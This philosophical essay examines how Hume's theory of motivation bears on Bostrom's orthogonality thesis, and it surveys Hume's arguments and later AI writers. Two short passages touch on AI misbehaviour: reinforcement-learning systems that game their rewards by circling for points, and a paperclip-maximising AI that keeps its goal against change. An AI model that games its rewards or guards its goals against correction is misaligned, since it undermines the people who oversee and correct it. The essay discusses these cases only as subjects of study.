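# The Humean theory of motivation and the orthogonality thesis

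## What do the orthogonality thesis and the Humean theory of motivation say?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed it in *The Superintelligent Will* as a claim about advanced artificial agents, though it covers minds of every kind. The Humean theory of motivation, named after the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776), is a much older claim that belief alone never makes people act and that a desire is also needed. Bostrom himself compared the two. If learning about the world never creates a new desire by itself, an agent could learn a great deal and still want exactly what it wanted before.

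### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal means at right angles, so an agent's position on one axis doesn't determine its position on the other. In this picture, nearly every point on the graph represents an agent that could exist.

He uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Means-ends reasoning is working out how to get what one wants. Some critics dispute this definition because it leaves out wisdom and good judgement about what is worth wanting. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means to something else.

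One of Bostrom's examples is an artificial intelligence whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. A less intelligent version of this agent might pick up grains one at a time and lose count when the tide came in. A more intelligent one would foresee the tide, design sorting machines and raise the money to build them. The money and the machines are instrumental goals, which the agent would abandon if it found a faster method. It wants the count for its own sake. If Bostrom is right, becoming better at counting need not change the agent's fundamental goal.

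The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold very complex motives. Motives may also need to connect properly with an agent's decision-making to count as its motives, and that connection takes processing power. And an agent that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom treats these exceptions as minor, which seems fair, because they rule out only a few combinations of intelligence and goals and still allow a brilliant agent that wants only to count grains of sand.

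Thewording "in principle" matters more, because it limits the thesis to which agents are possible. The thesis does not cover how likely any of them are to exist, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates the thesis in similarly modest terms, as the claim that a trained system's being very good at means-end reasoning doesn't guarantee that it has any particular final goal, whether human welfare or the objective moral good.

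Some criticism of the orthogonality thesis is about likelihood rather than possibility. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses as highly unrealistic the well-known scenario of an AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclips because making them is its overriding goal. It argues that intelligence evolved in organisms that had to survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. If this is true of every creature that evolution has produced, it is a decent reason to expect few sand-counters. But it counts against the thesis only with the further premise that no intelligence could come about in any other way or with any other needs. In the paper that presents the thesis, Bostrom also claims that an AI with a simple goal like sand-counting would be easier to create than one with human-like values, but this separate claim could be false even if the thesis is true.

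### Belief, desire and the Humean theory of motivation

A woman sees rain and takes an umbrella. She wants to stay dry, and she believes that the umbrella will keep her dry. McGinn, in *Belief, Desire, and Action*, uses this case to show why both seem necessary. The wish to stay dry won't send her to the umbrella stand unless she believes that umbrellas keep rain off, and the belief won't send her there if she feels like getting wet today. (McGinn himself doubts that all action fits the pattern. Flexing a finger, he thinks, takes a desire but no belief about means. That example is no threat to the Humean theory of motivation, which is about what belief can do without desire.)

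A belief represents the world as being a certain way, and it is mistaken if the world is otherwise. If someone believes her umbrella is intact but it has a hole, her belief is mistaken. A desire disposes an agent to bring something about. Getting wet frustrates her desire to stay dry, but it doesn't make the desire false.

Philosophers use "desire" more broadly than other people do. According to PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, the word often means a motivational mental state, with no implication of craving. Someone who reluctantly fills in a tax return still counts as wanting to do it, or at least as wanting to avoid the fine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives more precise accounts. On the simplest, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This absurdly implies that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. On a better account, she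 desires something if she tends to take whatever actions she believes are likely to bring it about.

The Humean theory of motivation is the view that a belief can motivate action only together with a desire that the belief did not produce by itself. An anti-Humean theory is any view on which some beliefs can motivate action by themselves, or can produce new desires without help from an existing desire.

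The clause about producing desires helps determine who counts as a Humean. Someone might give $200 to Oxfam because she believes she is morally obligated to. According to PhilPapers, some rationalists grant that she wanted to give the money but hold that her belief produced this desire directly, without an earlier desire such as a general desire to do what morality requires. These rationalists accept that every action needs a desire, but they are still anti-Humeans in the sense used here.

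Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, closes this gap by splitting the theory into two propositions:

- Desire is necessary for action, and no mental state is necessary beyond a desire and a means-end belief.
- Reasoning can end in a changed desire only if it started from a desire, among other things.

The philosopher Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), defends a weaker theory that leaves out the proposition about reasoning. Sinhababu objects that without this proposition, reason looks like the master of the passions, when Hume had called it their slave. The stronger version is the relevant one for the orthogonality thesis, because a belief that produced its own desire would restrict an agent's goals just as surely as a belief that moved the agent directly.

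Humeans disagree about which agents the theory covers. Some regard it as a conceptual truth about action, which would make it true of every possible agent. Sinhababu claims only that it is true of human beings, and says he doesn't think it is a necessary truth. A claim about human psychology isn't enough on its own to establish Bostrom's thesis, which is about all possible agents.

### Four claims that carry Hume's name

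The theory of motivation is one of at least four claims that philosophers call Humean:

- Motivation: no belief moves anyone to act without a desire that the belief did not produce by itself.
- Reasons: what a person has reason to do depends on her desires.
- Rationality: practical reason can criticise someone's choice of means but not her final goals. This view also goes by the name of instrumentalism.
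- Inference: no conclusion about what ought to be done follows from purely factual premises. This is the is-ought gap.

Hume may not have held every view called "Humean". Schroeder, in *The Humean Theory of Reasons*, thinks there is an excellent case that Hume did not hold the view about reasons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) reports disagreement over whether he held the one about motivation. More importantly here, the four views are independent enough that a person can accept one and reject another.

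In the claim about reasons, "reason" means a normative reason, a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not anyone acts on it. Schroeder's example is a party with dancing. Ronnie likes to dance and Bradley can't stand it, so the dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go and for Bradley to stay away. Humeans about reasons think that every reason depends on a desire, as Ronnie's does. But suppose that Katie needs help and a passer-by has no desire that helping would serve. Katie's need seems to be a reason for anybody to help her. Someone who accepts the Humean claim about motivation but rejects the one about reasons can say that the passer-by has a reason to help but won't, because she has no desire that would move her to.

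Smith holds a position of this type. He is a Humean about motivation, but he calls his theory of reasons anti-Humean because he expects that all agents, given full information and time to resolve the conflicts among their desires, would end up with the same desires. Schroeder defends the claim about reasons without relying on the claim about motivation. The usual argument from motivation to reasons adds the premise that a reason must be able to motivate the person who has it. The *Reasons for Action* entry finds no reading of "able to motivate" on which this argument looks plausible and doesn't assume its conclusion.

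Sinhababu (2011), in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, offers matching formulas for motivation and rationality, on which agents do whatever maximises expected desire satisfaction and it is rational for them to do so. The expected satisfaction of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of how far each would satisfy the agent's desires multiplied by how probable the agent thinks it is. For example, a $1 ticket with a 1 per cent chance of paying $500 has an expected payout of 0.01 × $500 = $5, so a person who wants money, and wants each dollar equally, does well to buy it.

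The philosopher Christine Korsgaard objected that if both formulas are true, irrational action is impossible, because people always do what it is rational for them to do. Her example is Howard, a man in his thirties who needs a course of injections now to live past fifty. He agrees that a long and happy life is the greater good, but he refuses the injections because they horrify him. Sinhababu replies that the two formulas should use different measures of desire. What Howard does depends on the force of his desires at that moment, when the needle is close and vivid, while what it is rational for him to do depends on their standing strength. Even someone who accepts both claims therefore has to distinguish them.

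One can also accept the claim about motivation and reject the one about rationality outright. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. A Humean about motivation can explain everything this man does by his desires. Parfit judged the preference itself irrational, and a Humean about motivation can consistently agree.

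The is-ought gap is a claim about inference, and it is independent of the Humean claim about motivation. Suppose a child is about to drink from a poisoned well. According to the is-ought gap, "you ought to stop her" does not follow from the facts about the well and the child. The argument needs another premise, such as that one ought to prevent the deaths of children. Someone could accept the gap but reject the Humean claim, because she thinks that she knows the extra premise by reflection and that knowing it moves her without any desire. Fake Nous' *Moral Motivation*, a blog post adapted from a chapter of the book *Ethical Intuitionism*, defends the view that such knowledge can move us, arguing that reason sometimes produces moral judgements and that these can motivate independently of desire. Someone else could accept the Humean claim but reject the gap, believing that the "ought" follows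 strictly from the facts but would not motivate anyone who had no desire it could connect with.

### Moral beliefs

Much of the debate over the Humean theory of motivation concerns beliefs about right and wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the contrasting example of a belief that an antibiotic will cure an infection, which by itself seems not to motivate someone who doesn't care about being cured. Moral judgements seem different, because people who judge that they ought to keep a promise usually feel at least some inclination to keep it.

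Three terms recur in arguments about these theses. Cognitivism is the view that moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false. Judgement internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must have some motivation to do it. Moral realism is the view that moral judgements can be true or false and that some are literally true.

Cognitivism and judgement internalism are hard to combine with the Humean theory. If moral judgements are beliefs, and they motivate by their very nature, then some beliefs do too, which Humeans deny. Sinhababu, who takes the puzzle from Smith, concludes that nobody can hold the strong version of the theory together with both of the other views. Moral realism alone does not settle which to give up. Smith and Peter Railton are realists who accept some form of the Humean theory, while Thomas Nagel and John McDowell reject it. A realist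 who gives up judgement internalism can accept that an agent might know exactly what is right and have no motivation to do it.

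## How does the Humean theory support orthogonality?

Bostrom uses Hume to answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would work out what is good, that this would change what it wanted, and that it therefore couldn't go on counting grains of sand. If the Humean theory is true, this reasoning fails at the step from belief to motivation. But answering an objection to orthogonality doesn't show that orthogonality is true, and a positive argument for it needs more than Hume provides.

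### The motivating-belief objection

The objection has three premises:

1. Any agent with enough intelligence will acquire certain beliefs about what is good.
2. These beliefs motivate by themselves, without help from any desire the agent already had.
3. This motivation prevails over the agent's other desires.

If all three are true, a highly intelligent agent can't pursue a final goal that conflicts with what it believes to be good.

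Suppose the sand-counter becomes intelligent enough to realise that relieving suffering matters more than knowing how many grains there are on Boracay. This belief gives it some motivation to relieve suffering, although nothing it wanted before had anything to do with suffering. The new motivation is stronger than its wish to count, so it leaves the beach. The objection needs every one of these steps. An agent that never formed the belief would go on counting. So would an agent that formed it and didn't care, or one that cared a little but wanted the count more. (Bostrom's own statement of the objection leaves out the premise about which motivation wins, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.)

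The premises also have to hold for every possible agent. If beliefs about suffering motivated most agents but not all, the sand-counter could be an exception. This is why Bostrom refers to beliefs that would "necessarily" produce certain motivations.

Humeans deny premise 2, though they can accept that intelligence brings moral knowledge. They think the sand-counter's new belief will motivate it only if it already has a relevant desire, such as a desire to do whatever is best. Without one, it can know that relieving suffering is better and still keep counting.

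Bostrom claims only that the Humean theory would support the orthogonality thesis "by undercutting one possible objection to it". He thinks the thesis could hold without the theory, because there are other ways to resist the objection.

Philosophers do defend such arguments. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, by Leonard Dung, attributes one version to Olle Häggström. It combines moral realism and judgement internalism with the claim that we can know moral truths. On this argument, a superintelligence (an agent far more intelligent than any human) would know the moral truths and, by internalism, be motivated to act on them. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 per cent of the specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, against 45 per cent for the opposite view. The share who hold both is probably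 smaller than one would expect from these figures, because Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

Dung doesn't think internalism can support the argument. Many internalists hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Many also allow that other desires can defeat moral motivation, which conflicts with premise 3. The strictest internalists make no exception for abnormal or irrational agents. But they can still accept that a professor of ethics could write excellent papers and be completely unmoved, as long as they deny that the professor is making genuine moral judgements. They would have to say the same about a machine that called killing wrong and then killed everyone. If genuine moral belief requires motivation in every case, it's no longer obvious that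 intelligence leads to it.

### Modal separability

A positive argument for orthogonality must give some reason to think that nearly every combination of intelligence and final goal is possible. Hume's wider philosophy seems to offer one. He denied that there are necessary connections between distinct existences, which means that either of two distinct things could exist without the other. For example, we have always found that fire gives off heat, but there is no contradiction in the idea of a cold fire.

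In *The Moral Problem*, Smith applied this to the mind. He called beliefs and desires "distinct existences", borrowing Hume's phrase, and held that for any belief and any desire, an agent could have one and lack the other. This claim is called modal separability because it concerns what is possible, not what usually happens.

The Humean theory seems to support the orthogonality thesis. On this theory, beliefs and desires are distinct, so any set of beliefs can go with any set of desires. If an agent's beliefs determine its intelligence and its desires determine its final goals, then any level of intelligence can go with any final goal.

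This argument doesn't justify the step from single beliefs and desires to whole sets of them. A chess club can exist without any particular member, but not without any members. Similarly, an agent might be able to hold any given belief without any given desire, but not a rich set of beliefs without any desires. Some philosophers think that a creature that wanted nothing wouldn't count as believing anything. One could repair the argument by assuming that distinct things can be recombined in any pattern, but this is a much stronger principle and needs its own defence.

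Desires also depend on concepts. Nobody can want to prove a theorem without some idea of what it states. This seems to me a minor exception, since more intelligent agents generally have more concepts and therefore more possible goals.

A more serious problem is that intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, is a skill and not a set of beliefs. Someone could memorise an encyclopaedia and still have little intelligence. Acquiring the skill might require motives such as curiosity or a willingness to check one's own work. If so, intelligence and desire could be connected even though belief and desire are not. A defender of orthogonality can reply that the sand-counter would be curious anyway, because knowledge helps it count. This reply works well for an agent that already understands how useful knowledge is, but less well for one that has only begun to learn.

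The argument also establishes only a weak kind of possibility. Hume thought that causes and effects are distinct existences, so a fire without heat is possible in his sense, though nobody should expect to see one. Likewise, moral beliefs and moral desires could be separable even if the beliefs cause the desires in every agent anyone will ever meet. This doesn't hurt Bostrom's thesis, which is only about possibility, but it means that the argument doesn't show which agents people could actually build.

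Modal separability is therefore a different claim from the Humean theory of motivation. Separability means that no belief has to bring a desire with it, while the Humean theory holds that no belief in fact produces a desire unaided. Either is enough to defeat the motivating-belief objection, which needs a necessary connection, but separability leaves more room for reason to shape goals. Looking back on his book, Smith still thought that Hume was right about motivation and that some form of moral rationalism, roughly the view that moral requirements are requirements of reason, was correct. He hoped that fully rational agents would come to share the same desires. This doesn't directly threaten Bostrom's thesis, because an agent could be a brilliant planner and still fall well short of full rationality in Smith's sense.

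In one respect, a positive argument for orthogonality needs less than the Humean theory. The orthogonality thesis requires that for each level of intelligence and each final goal, at least one possible agent has both, while the Humean theory in its most ambitious form is about all agents. It would be enough to show that some possible agents, at every level of intelligence and with nearly any goal, keep their goals separate from their beliefs, even if humans turned out not to.

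### How writers on AI have used Hume

In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong called the orthogonality thesis analogous to Hume's view that reason and morality are independent. He considered the thesis narrower because "intelligence" and "final goals" carry fewer assumptions about how an agent ought to behave. He then set aside the debate about moral realism and based his argument on which agent designs are possible.

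One such design is an agent with a utility function, a rule that assigns a score to each outcome. The agent predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the one with the highest expected score. If programmers supply the function, they can replace it without changing the rest of the agent. Armstrong says orthogonality is trivially true for agents built like this. But many possible agents, including humans, aren't, so he also makes an argument about agents in general. If orthogonality were false, there would be some goal that no highly capable agent could have. A society with a million years, enormous resources and every incentive to build an agent with that goal would then have to fail, which Armstrong finds extraordinarily hard to believe.

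I think Armstrong is right that this is a lot to believe, but someone who accepted all three premises of the motivating-belief objection would believe it. They would expect every design to fail once it became intelligent enough to see what was good. Armstrong's argument shows how much they have to accept, but it doesn't refute their view. He also admits that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, and he excludes some goals, such as one so complicated that describing it would take five planets' worth of material.

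Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, cite Hume's view that reason is the slave of passion and that no passion can be rationally derived. They take this to mean that an artificial general intelligence (an AI that equals or exceeds humans at a wide variety of cognitive tasks) will use its intelligence to achieve its goals and won't conclude that they are pointless. They infer that good goals won't emerge automatically as a system gets smarter, which goes beyond what Bostrom took from Hume. Even if reasoning can't produce a new passion, other things might, as habit and company do in people. So we can't predict from Hume's claim about reason alone what will happen to a system's goals as it develops.

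*What might superintelligences value?*, a 2015 essay from Oxford University Press, presents the issue as a dispute between Humeans and Kantians, the followers of Immanuel Kant. As the essay describes them, Humeans hold that desires are beyond rational criticism, while Kantians hold that knowledge should change what we want and that the desires of rational beings will ultimately converge. Most popular discussion of superintelligence takes the Humean side. According to the essay, this is reasonable because artificial minds could vary so much. Some might come from programs for winning chess games and others from programs for empathising with lonely people.

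It then describes how the Kantians could be right. Every rational agent wants knowledge, since knowledge helps with almost any goal. Superintelligences trying to understand the universe completely might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, and this discovery might transform the desires of any rational agent. This is the motivating-belief objection again, with a belief about cosmic purpose in place of an ordinary moral belief. The possibility isn't especially comforting, because human beings might be irrelevant to that purpose.

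In a comment on the essay, a reader rightly objected that Hume never denied that facts can change desires. If you want to drink what's in a glass because you think it's gin, you'll stop wanting to when you learn it's gasoline. But you lose only an instrumental desire, and your desire for gin can remain unchanged. The orthogonality thesis is about final goals, so it requires only the narrower claim that facts don't have to change those.

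### Doubting orthogonality without rejecting Hume

A Humean can accept everything above and still expect intelligent agents to have fairly decent goals. Perhaps agents learn well only if they start with certain desires. Intelligent agents would then tend to have those desires, even if no belief motivates by itself.

People sometimes support this expectation with examples. In a summary of his paper, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Armstrong gives counterexamples, including the physicist Philipp Lenard, who did support them, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme. Neither set of examples is a proper sample, but even if Aaronson is right about the overall pattern, one brilliant and cruel scientist shows that the combination is possible.

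Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, gives a more developed argument. He suggests that the capacity to respond to evidence may share a root with the capacity to detect ethically relevant features of a situation, such as harm to others, and respond to them appropriately. If it does, designers who left ethical sensitivity out of a highly intelligent system might seriously damage its ability to solve problems.

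Some of Railton's evidence comes from research on psychopaths, which finds that they have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, including for themselves, despite their popular image as cold and masterful planners. He thinks this helps explain why they have trouble sticking to long-term plans. He also discusses how infants learn. An infant who refused to trust people until they had proved reliable would miss the experiences that could show her whom to trust. By their second year, children spontaneously try to help adults, even strangers, with tasks they are failing at. Two-year-olds are said to be about as good as chimpanzees of the same age at solving problems alone, but they can also join in a shared task and share the rewards. Railton attributes much of the later growth of human intelligence to this kind of cooperation.

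All of this evidence is about humans. Psychopathy might damage planning and moral concern separately, and an artificial system needn't learn the way an infant does. Railton calls the evidence from psychopathy suggestive. He also grants that "Machiavellian" people, who manipulate others for gain, can be quite intelligent by conventional measures and do well for a long time. He argues that they exploit communities of knowledge that people like them couldn't build and sustain. Even if he's right, a successful exploiter is still an intelligent agent with bad goals. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), he compares moral competence to competence in a language, which doesn't guarantee that a speaker will be honest.

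Dung replies that moral understanding doesn't entail moral motivation. The orthogonality thesis allows a superintelligence to be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, it has no instrumental reason to change that goal, because changing it would usually mean fewer paperclips. Dung compares this to wanting your football team to win. If you gave up that goal, you might join the other side, which would hurt your team's chances.

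This is a good reply to anyone who infers good goals from moral knowledge alone. But it depends on the assumption that something can motivate an agent only by contributing to goals it already has. That is close to the Humean theory itself, so the reply won't persuade an anti-Humean, who thinks that a belief can change a goal without serving an earlier one. (Dung states the assumption openly and makes his conclusion conditional on it.)

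I'm also not sure that the reply fully meets Railton's argument. In Railton's account, infants start out curious, trusting and cooperative, and these motives help them to learn. They don't first understand morality and then find out whether they care about it. Dung says that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, one would have to show that an agent can't have or learn certain abilities without particular final goals, and he thinks that Railton doesn't attempt this. Railton's account comes fairly close to attempting it, although an artificial agent might cooperate purely as a means, or be curious and still want above all to count sand.

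Dung's evidence that abilities don't depend on particular goals comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward that its designers specify. Designers can use the same methods with more or less any reward, including silly ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles endlessly because this earned points. Dung thinks it plausible, though not certain, that the reward determines the system's final goal. If it does, skill and goals vary independently in these systems. He leaves open whether such varied rewards could also produce general intelligence, the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems. If only some rewards could, training an agent to be generally intelligent would restrict the goals it could have, and a Humean could accept this without changing her theory of motivation.

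## How did Hume argue that reason alone cannot motivate?

Hume's arguments come from *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), mostly from two short sections. *Of the influencing motives of the will* attacks the popular idea that reason and passion fight for control of us and that a good person lets reason win. It argues that reason alone can never move anyone to act and can never oppose a passion. *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* uses this conclusion to argue that we don't learn right and wrong by reasoning alone.

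Hume uses "passion" broadly, to cover desire, aversion, hope, fear, grief and joy, as well as instincts such as kindness to children. His use of "reason" is less clear, and Pigden, in *Hume on Motivation and Virtue*, finds evidence for three meanings: the ability to form beliefs of any kind, the ability to infer new beliefs, and the ability to infer them from ideas rather than from present sensations and feelings. Hume's claim that reason alone cannot motivate covers every belief only if he meant the first. If he meant inference, a belief that came straight from the senses might still motivate someone without a passion's help. "Alone" is clearer, and Pigden takes it to mean without the help of a passion that the person already has.

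### Indifference

Hume begins by dividing reasoning into two kinds, and he claims that neither can move us by itself:

1. All reasoning either compares ideas, as mathematics does, or traces causes and effects through experience.
2. Comparing ideas affects what we do only by helping us to judge causes and effects.
3. Judgements about causes and effects don't move us if we are indifferent to both.
4. So reasoning moves us only if there is something we care about.

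Hume's example of comparing ideas is a merchant adding up his accounts with someone. The merchant does the sum because he wants to know how much money will pay his debt. If he didn't care about paying, the total would only be a fact about numbers.

Knowledge of causes works the same way. Suppose a chemist tells a dinner guest that copper salts turn a flame green. If the guest has no interest in either, she'll do nothing. If she is planning a firework display, she may buy some copper salts. Her belief is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what she wants. In Hume's terms, reason directs the impulse but doesn't create it.

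The usual objection is that the first premise assumes what Hume has to prove. Both kinds of reasoning on his list end in beliefs, but many philosophers think there is also practical reasoning, which ends in a decision. For example, a man remembers that he promised to meet a friend at noon, sees that it is nearly noon, and decides to leave. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, asks why this shouldn't count as a third kind, and says that anyone who needed convincing of Hume's conclusion would be very unlikely to grant the premise. Some of Hume's contemporaries would have rejected it. Pigden quotes John Balguy, who thought that a person with no compassion might still help someone in distress "merely from the reason of the thing".

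*Hume's Reasons* defends Hume against this charge. It reads him as arguing for the restriction on the grounds that the function of reason is to represent things accurately, and that a faculty with that function can't produce action on its own. This is an improvement, but Balguy could reply that reason also has the function of settling what to do.

One can also read the argument as an appeal to experience. On Pigden's version, the human mind is structured so that a person can hold any belief or combination of beliefs that reasoning could give her and remain unmoved. Whatever does move her must therefore be some other kind of state. This doesn't beg the question, but it is a generalisation about people, so it has to hold in hard cases too. The belief about copper salts is an easy case, because nobody expects it to move a person who has no use for them. The belief that one ought to pull a drowning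 child out of a pond is much harder, and Hume's examples of merchants and causes don't address it.

### Contrary impulses

Hume next argues that reason can't oppose a passion. He thinks only a contrary impulse can stop an impulse, and anything that could produce a contrary impulse could also move us by itself if no passion opposed it. Since reason can't move us by itself, it can't oppose a passion. He concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

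Hume argued that when passion seems to defeat reason, one passion has in fact defeated another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* illustrates the view he rejects with a woman who eats another slice of cake although she knows it is bad for her and values her health. People often say that passion has defeated reason in such a case. For Hume, her desire for cake has defeated her wish to be healthy, and her belief that the cake is bad for her could have restrained her only through that wish.

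This argument takes the conclusion of the previous one as a premise, so it can't be any more secure. The claim about pushing also needs a qualification. Hume accepts that reason can stop a passion without a contrary impulse, much as a cart will stop if someone unhitches the horse. A person who wants a fruit because she thinks it delicious will stop wanting it when someone convinces her that it isn't. Pigden builds this exception into his reconstruction, which allows a belief to conflict with a desire by contradicting another belief on which the desire depends.

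An opponent can then ask whether reason might also remove desires in other ways. Perhaps a man who realises that his lifelong ambition is worthless simply stops having it. Hume would have to say either that the man has discovered some ordinary fact, such as that success wouldn't make him happy, or that "worthless" expresses a change in his feelings. Hume can say this, but his premise about contrary impulses doesn't show that he's right.

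### Passions and truth

Hume's last argument is about representation rather than impulses. Reason, he says, is concerned with truth and falsehood. Beliefs can be true or false because they represent something. A passion doesn't represent anything, so it can't be true or false, and it can't conflict with truth or reason. According to Hume, being angry no more refers to another object than being "thirsty, or sick, or more than five foot high" does.

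The comparison with height is hard to accept. People are angry at someone, about something, and a desire for tea differs from a desire for coffee because it is about tea. Hume seems to agree in other places. Schmidt points out in *Hume and the Unity of Reasons* that Hume treats benevolence as directed at a person and as having that person's interest as its end.

Millgram argues that Hume denied that reason alone can motivate because of Hume's theory of ideas, which holds that ideas are like mental pictures that represent things by resembling them. Two pictures of the same thing can differ only in how vivid they are, since any other change would make them pictures of something else. A vivid picture of a golden mountain is a belief that there is one, and a faint picture is a fantasy. Finding more evidence for a belief makes it more vivid, but doesn't turn it into a desire. Hume had no other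 way to tell pictures of the same thing apart, so he concluded that desires aren't pictures. He withdrew the claim about vividness in an appendix to the *Treatise*, and his later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* doesn't repeat the argument. Millgram concludes that philosophers who reject this theory of ideas can't use the arguments that depend on it.

This goes a little too far, because part of Hume's argument survives even if desires are about things. Someone can grant that a desire for tea is about tea and still deny that it is false when there is no tea. But this version of the argument proves less than Hume wanted. It shows that reason can't endorse a desire by finding it true, as it can a belief. It doesn't show that a belief can't cause a desire, since things that are neither true nor false, such as bruises, can still have causes.

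### When can a passion be unreasonable?

Hume allows that a passion can be called unreasonable in two cases. The first is when it rests on a false supposition, like the terror of a man who hears his cat downstairs and thinks it is a burglar. The second is when we act on it by means that won't work, like drying a wet phone in an oven. Hume adds that even in these cases the judgement, strictly speaking, is unreasonable rather than the passion, and that the passion gives way once we correct the judgement.

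Hume argues that a preference is contrary to reason only when it rests on a mistaken belief. He says that reason has no objection to a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched, or to one who would accept his own total ruin to save a complete stranger from a trivial discomfort. Someone who would let the world end to avoid a scratch may understand both outcomes correctly.

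According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume means that reason by itself can't tell the two options apart. He is not recommending this preference or saying that nobody may condemn it. In his later discussion of morality, he says that actions can be praiseworthy or blameworthy but not reasonable or unreasonable.

Hume's remaining example concerns prudence. He claims that preferring one's own "acknowledg'd lesser good" to one's greater good is not contrary to reason either. The word "acknowledg'd" rules out a mistake about which good is greater. Korsgaard's Howard, who refuses his injections, would be an example of such a preference. Hume argues that a trivial good can produce the stronger desire if the circumstances favour it, and he finds this no more mysterious than a one-pound weight lifting a hundred pounds by leverage.

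### Calm passions

Hume thinks that people who seem to overrule their passions by thinking have mistaken one passion for reason, so these cases don't refute his argument. For example, a man furious at a colleague might reflect for a minute, decide to let it go, and feel that his reason has won.

Reasoning usually produces no noticeable emotion, and neither do some passions. Hume calls these calm passions and says that we know them more by their effects than by how they feel. They include instincts, such as benevolence, love of life and kindness to children, as well as a general desire for good and aversion to evil. People who judge by feeling mistake these passions for reasoning because the two feel alike. Hume gives the same explanation in *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense* for why we confuse moral feelings, which are often "soft and gentle", with ideas.

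A calm passion can be strong. Pigden gives the example of a reformed smoker who resists a cigarette and credits her reason. She feels her craving and hardly notices her desire to live a long life, yet that desire determines what she does. For Hume, strength of mind is the tendency of calm passions to prevail over violent ones, though he adds that nobody has it all the time.

This is a plausible account of many cases, and it shows that introspection can neither refute nor confirm Hume's view. If a quiet desire and a motivating belief would feel the same and lead to the same act, the smoker's behaviour is no evidence for one over the other. Hume needs his earlier arguments to show that a passion must be involved.

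It is also unclear what these passions are. Pigden observes that kindness to children, for most people, is a tendency to acquire desires about particular children when one meets them, rather than a standing desire that all children be happy. If such tendencies count as passions, Hume's theory becomes much easier to defend, perhaps too easy. A rationalist could say that decent people have a tendency to acquire a desire to do whatever they judge to be right. She would mean that their moral judgements produce new desires, but a Humean could call that same tendency another calm passion.

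### The influence argument

In his discussion of morality, Hume puts the inertness of reason to work. Morality influences what people feel and do. Reason alone has no such influence. So moral distinctions don't come from reason alone. In support of the first premise, he says that people often refrain from acts because they think them unjust, and that if morality had no influence, there would be no point in teaching its rules. (The famous passage on "is" and "ought" closes the same section, but makes a separate point.)

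Francis Snare compared this argument to a silly one about fish, which Sandis (2009) repeats in *Hume and the Debate on 'Motivating Reasons'*. No sort of fish interests me; trout do interest me; therefore trout are not fish. The reasoning is valid, but someone who thinks trout are fish will take my interest in them as proof that the first premise is false. In the same way, a rationalist who thinks we discover right and wrong by reasoning will take the influence of morality as proof that reason can move us.

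The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* identifies another weakness. Hume seems to assume that if reason alone can't produce action, it can't alone produce anything that produces action. This principle is doubtful, because a key-cutting machine can't open a front door but can make a key that will.

If the influence argument succeeds, it gives Hume's followers another answer to the motivating-belief objection. The answer Bostrom took from Hume is that the sand-counter could learn what is good without being moved by it. In the influence argument, Hume accepts that moral judgements move people but denies that reason alone could produce them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets him as holding that a purely rational being without feelings couldn't understand the difference between virtue and vice. A sand-counter without feelings, however intelligent,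 would therefore never form the moral judgements that were supposed to change its goal.

### Was Hume a Humean?

Philosophers often use "Humean" to mean "instrumentalist", but Hume may not have been an instrumentalist. Instrumentalists hold that reason at least requires us to take the means to our goals, while a sceptic about practical reason denies even this.

Millgram thinks that Hume was a sceptic, because Hume concludes that reasoning never ends in a desire or decision, even when it is about means. Suppose I want a persimmon and realise that there is one on top of the refrigerator. I have no competing desire, but I don't come to want to fetch it. An instrumentalist would call this irrational. On Millgram's reading, Hume would call it unusual, since people's desires normally spread from ends to means, but not an error. Korsgaard had already described a creature like this, which could work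 out the means to its ends without being moved by what it found.

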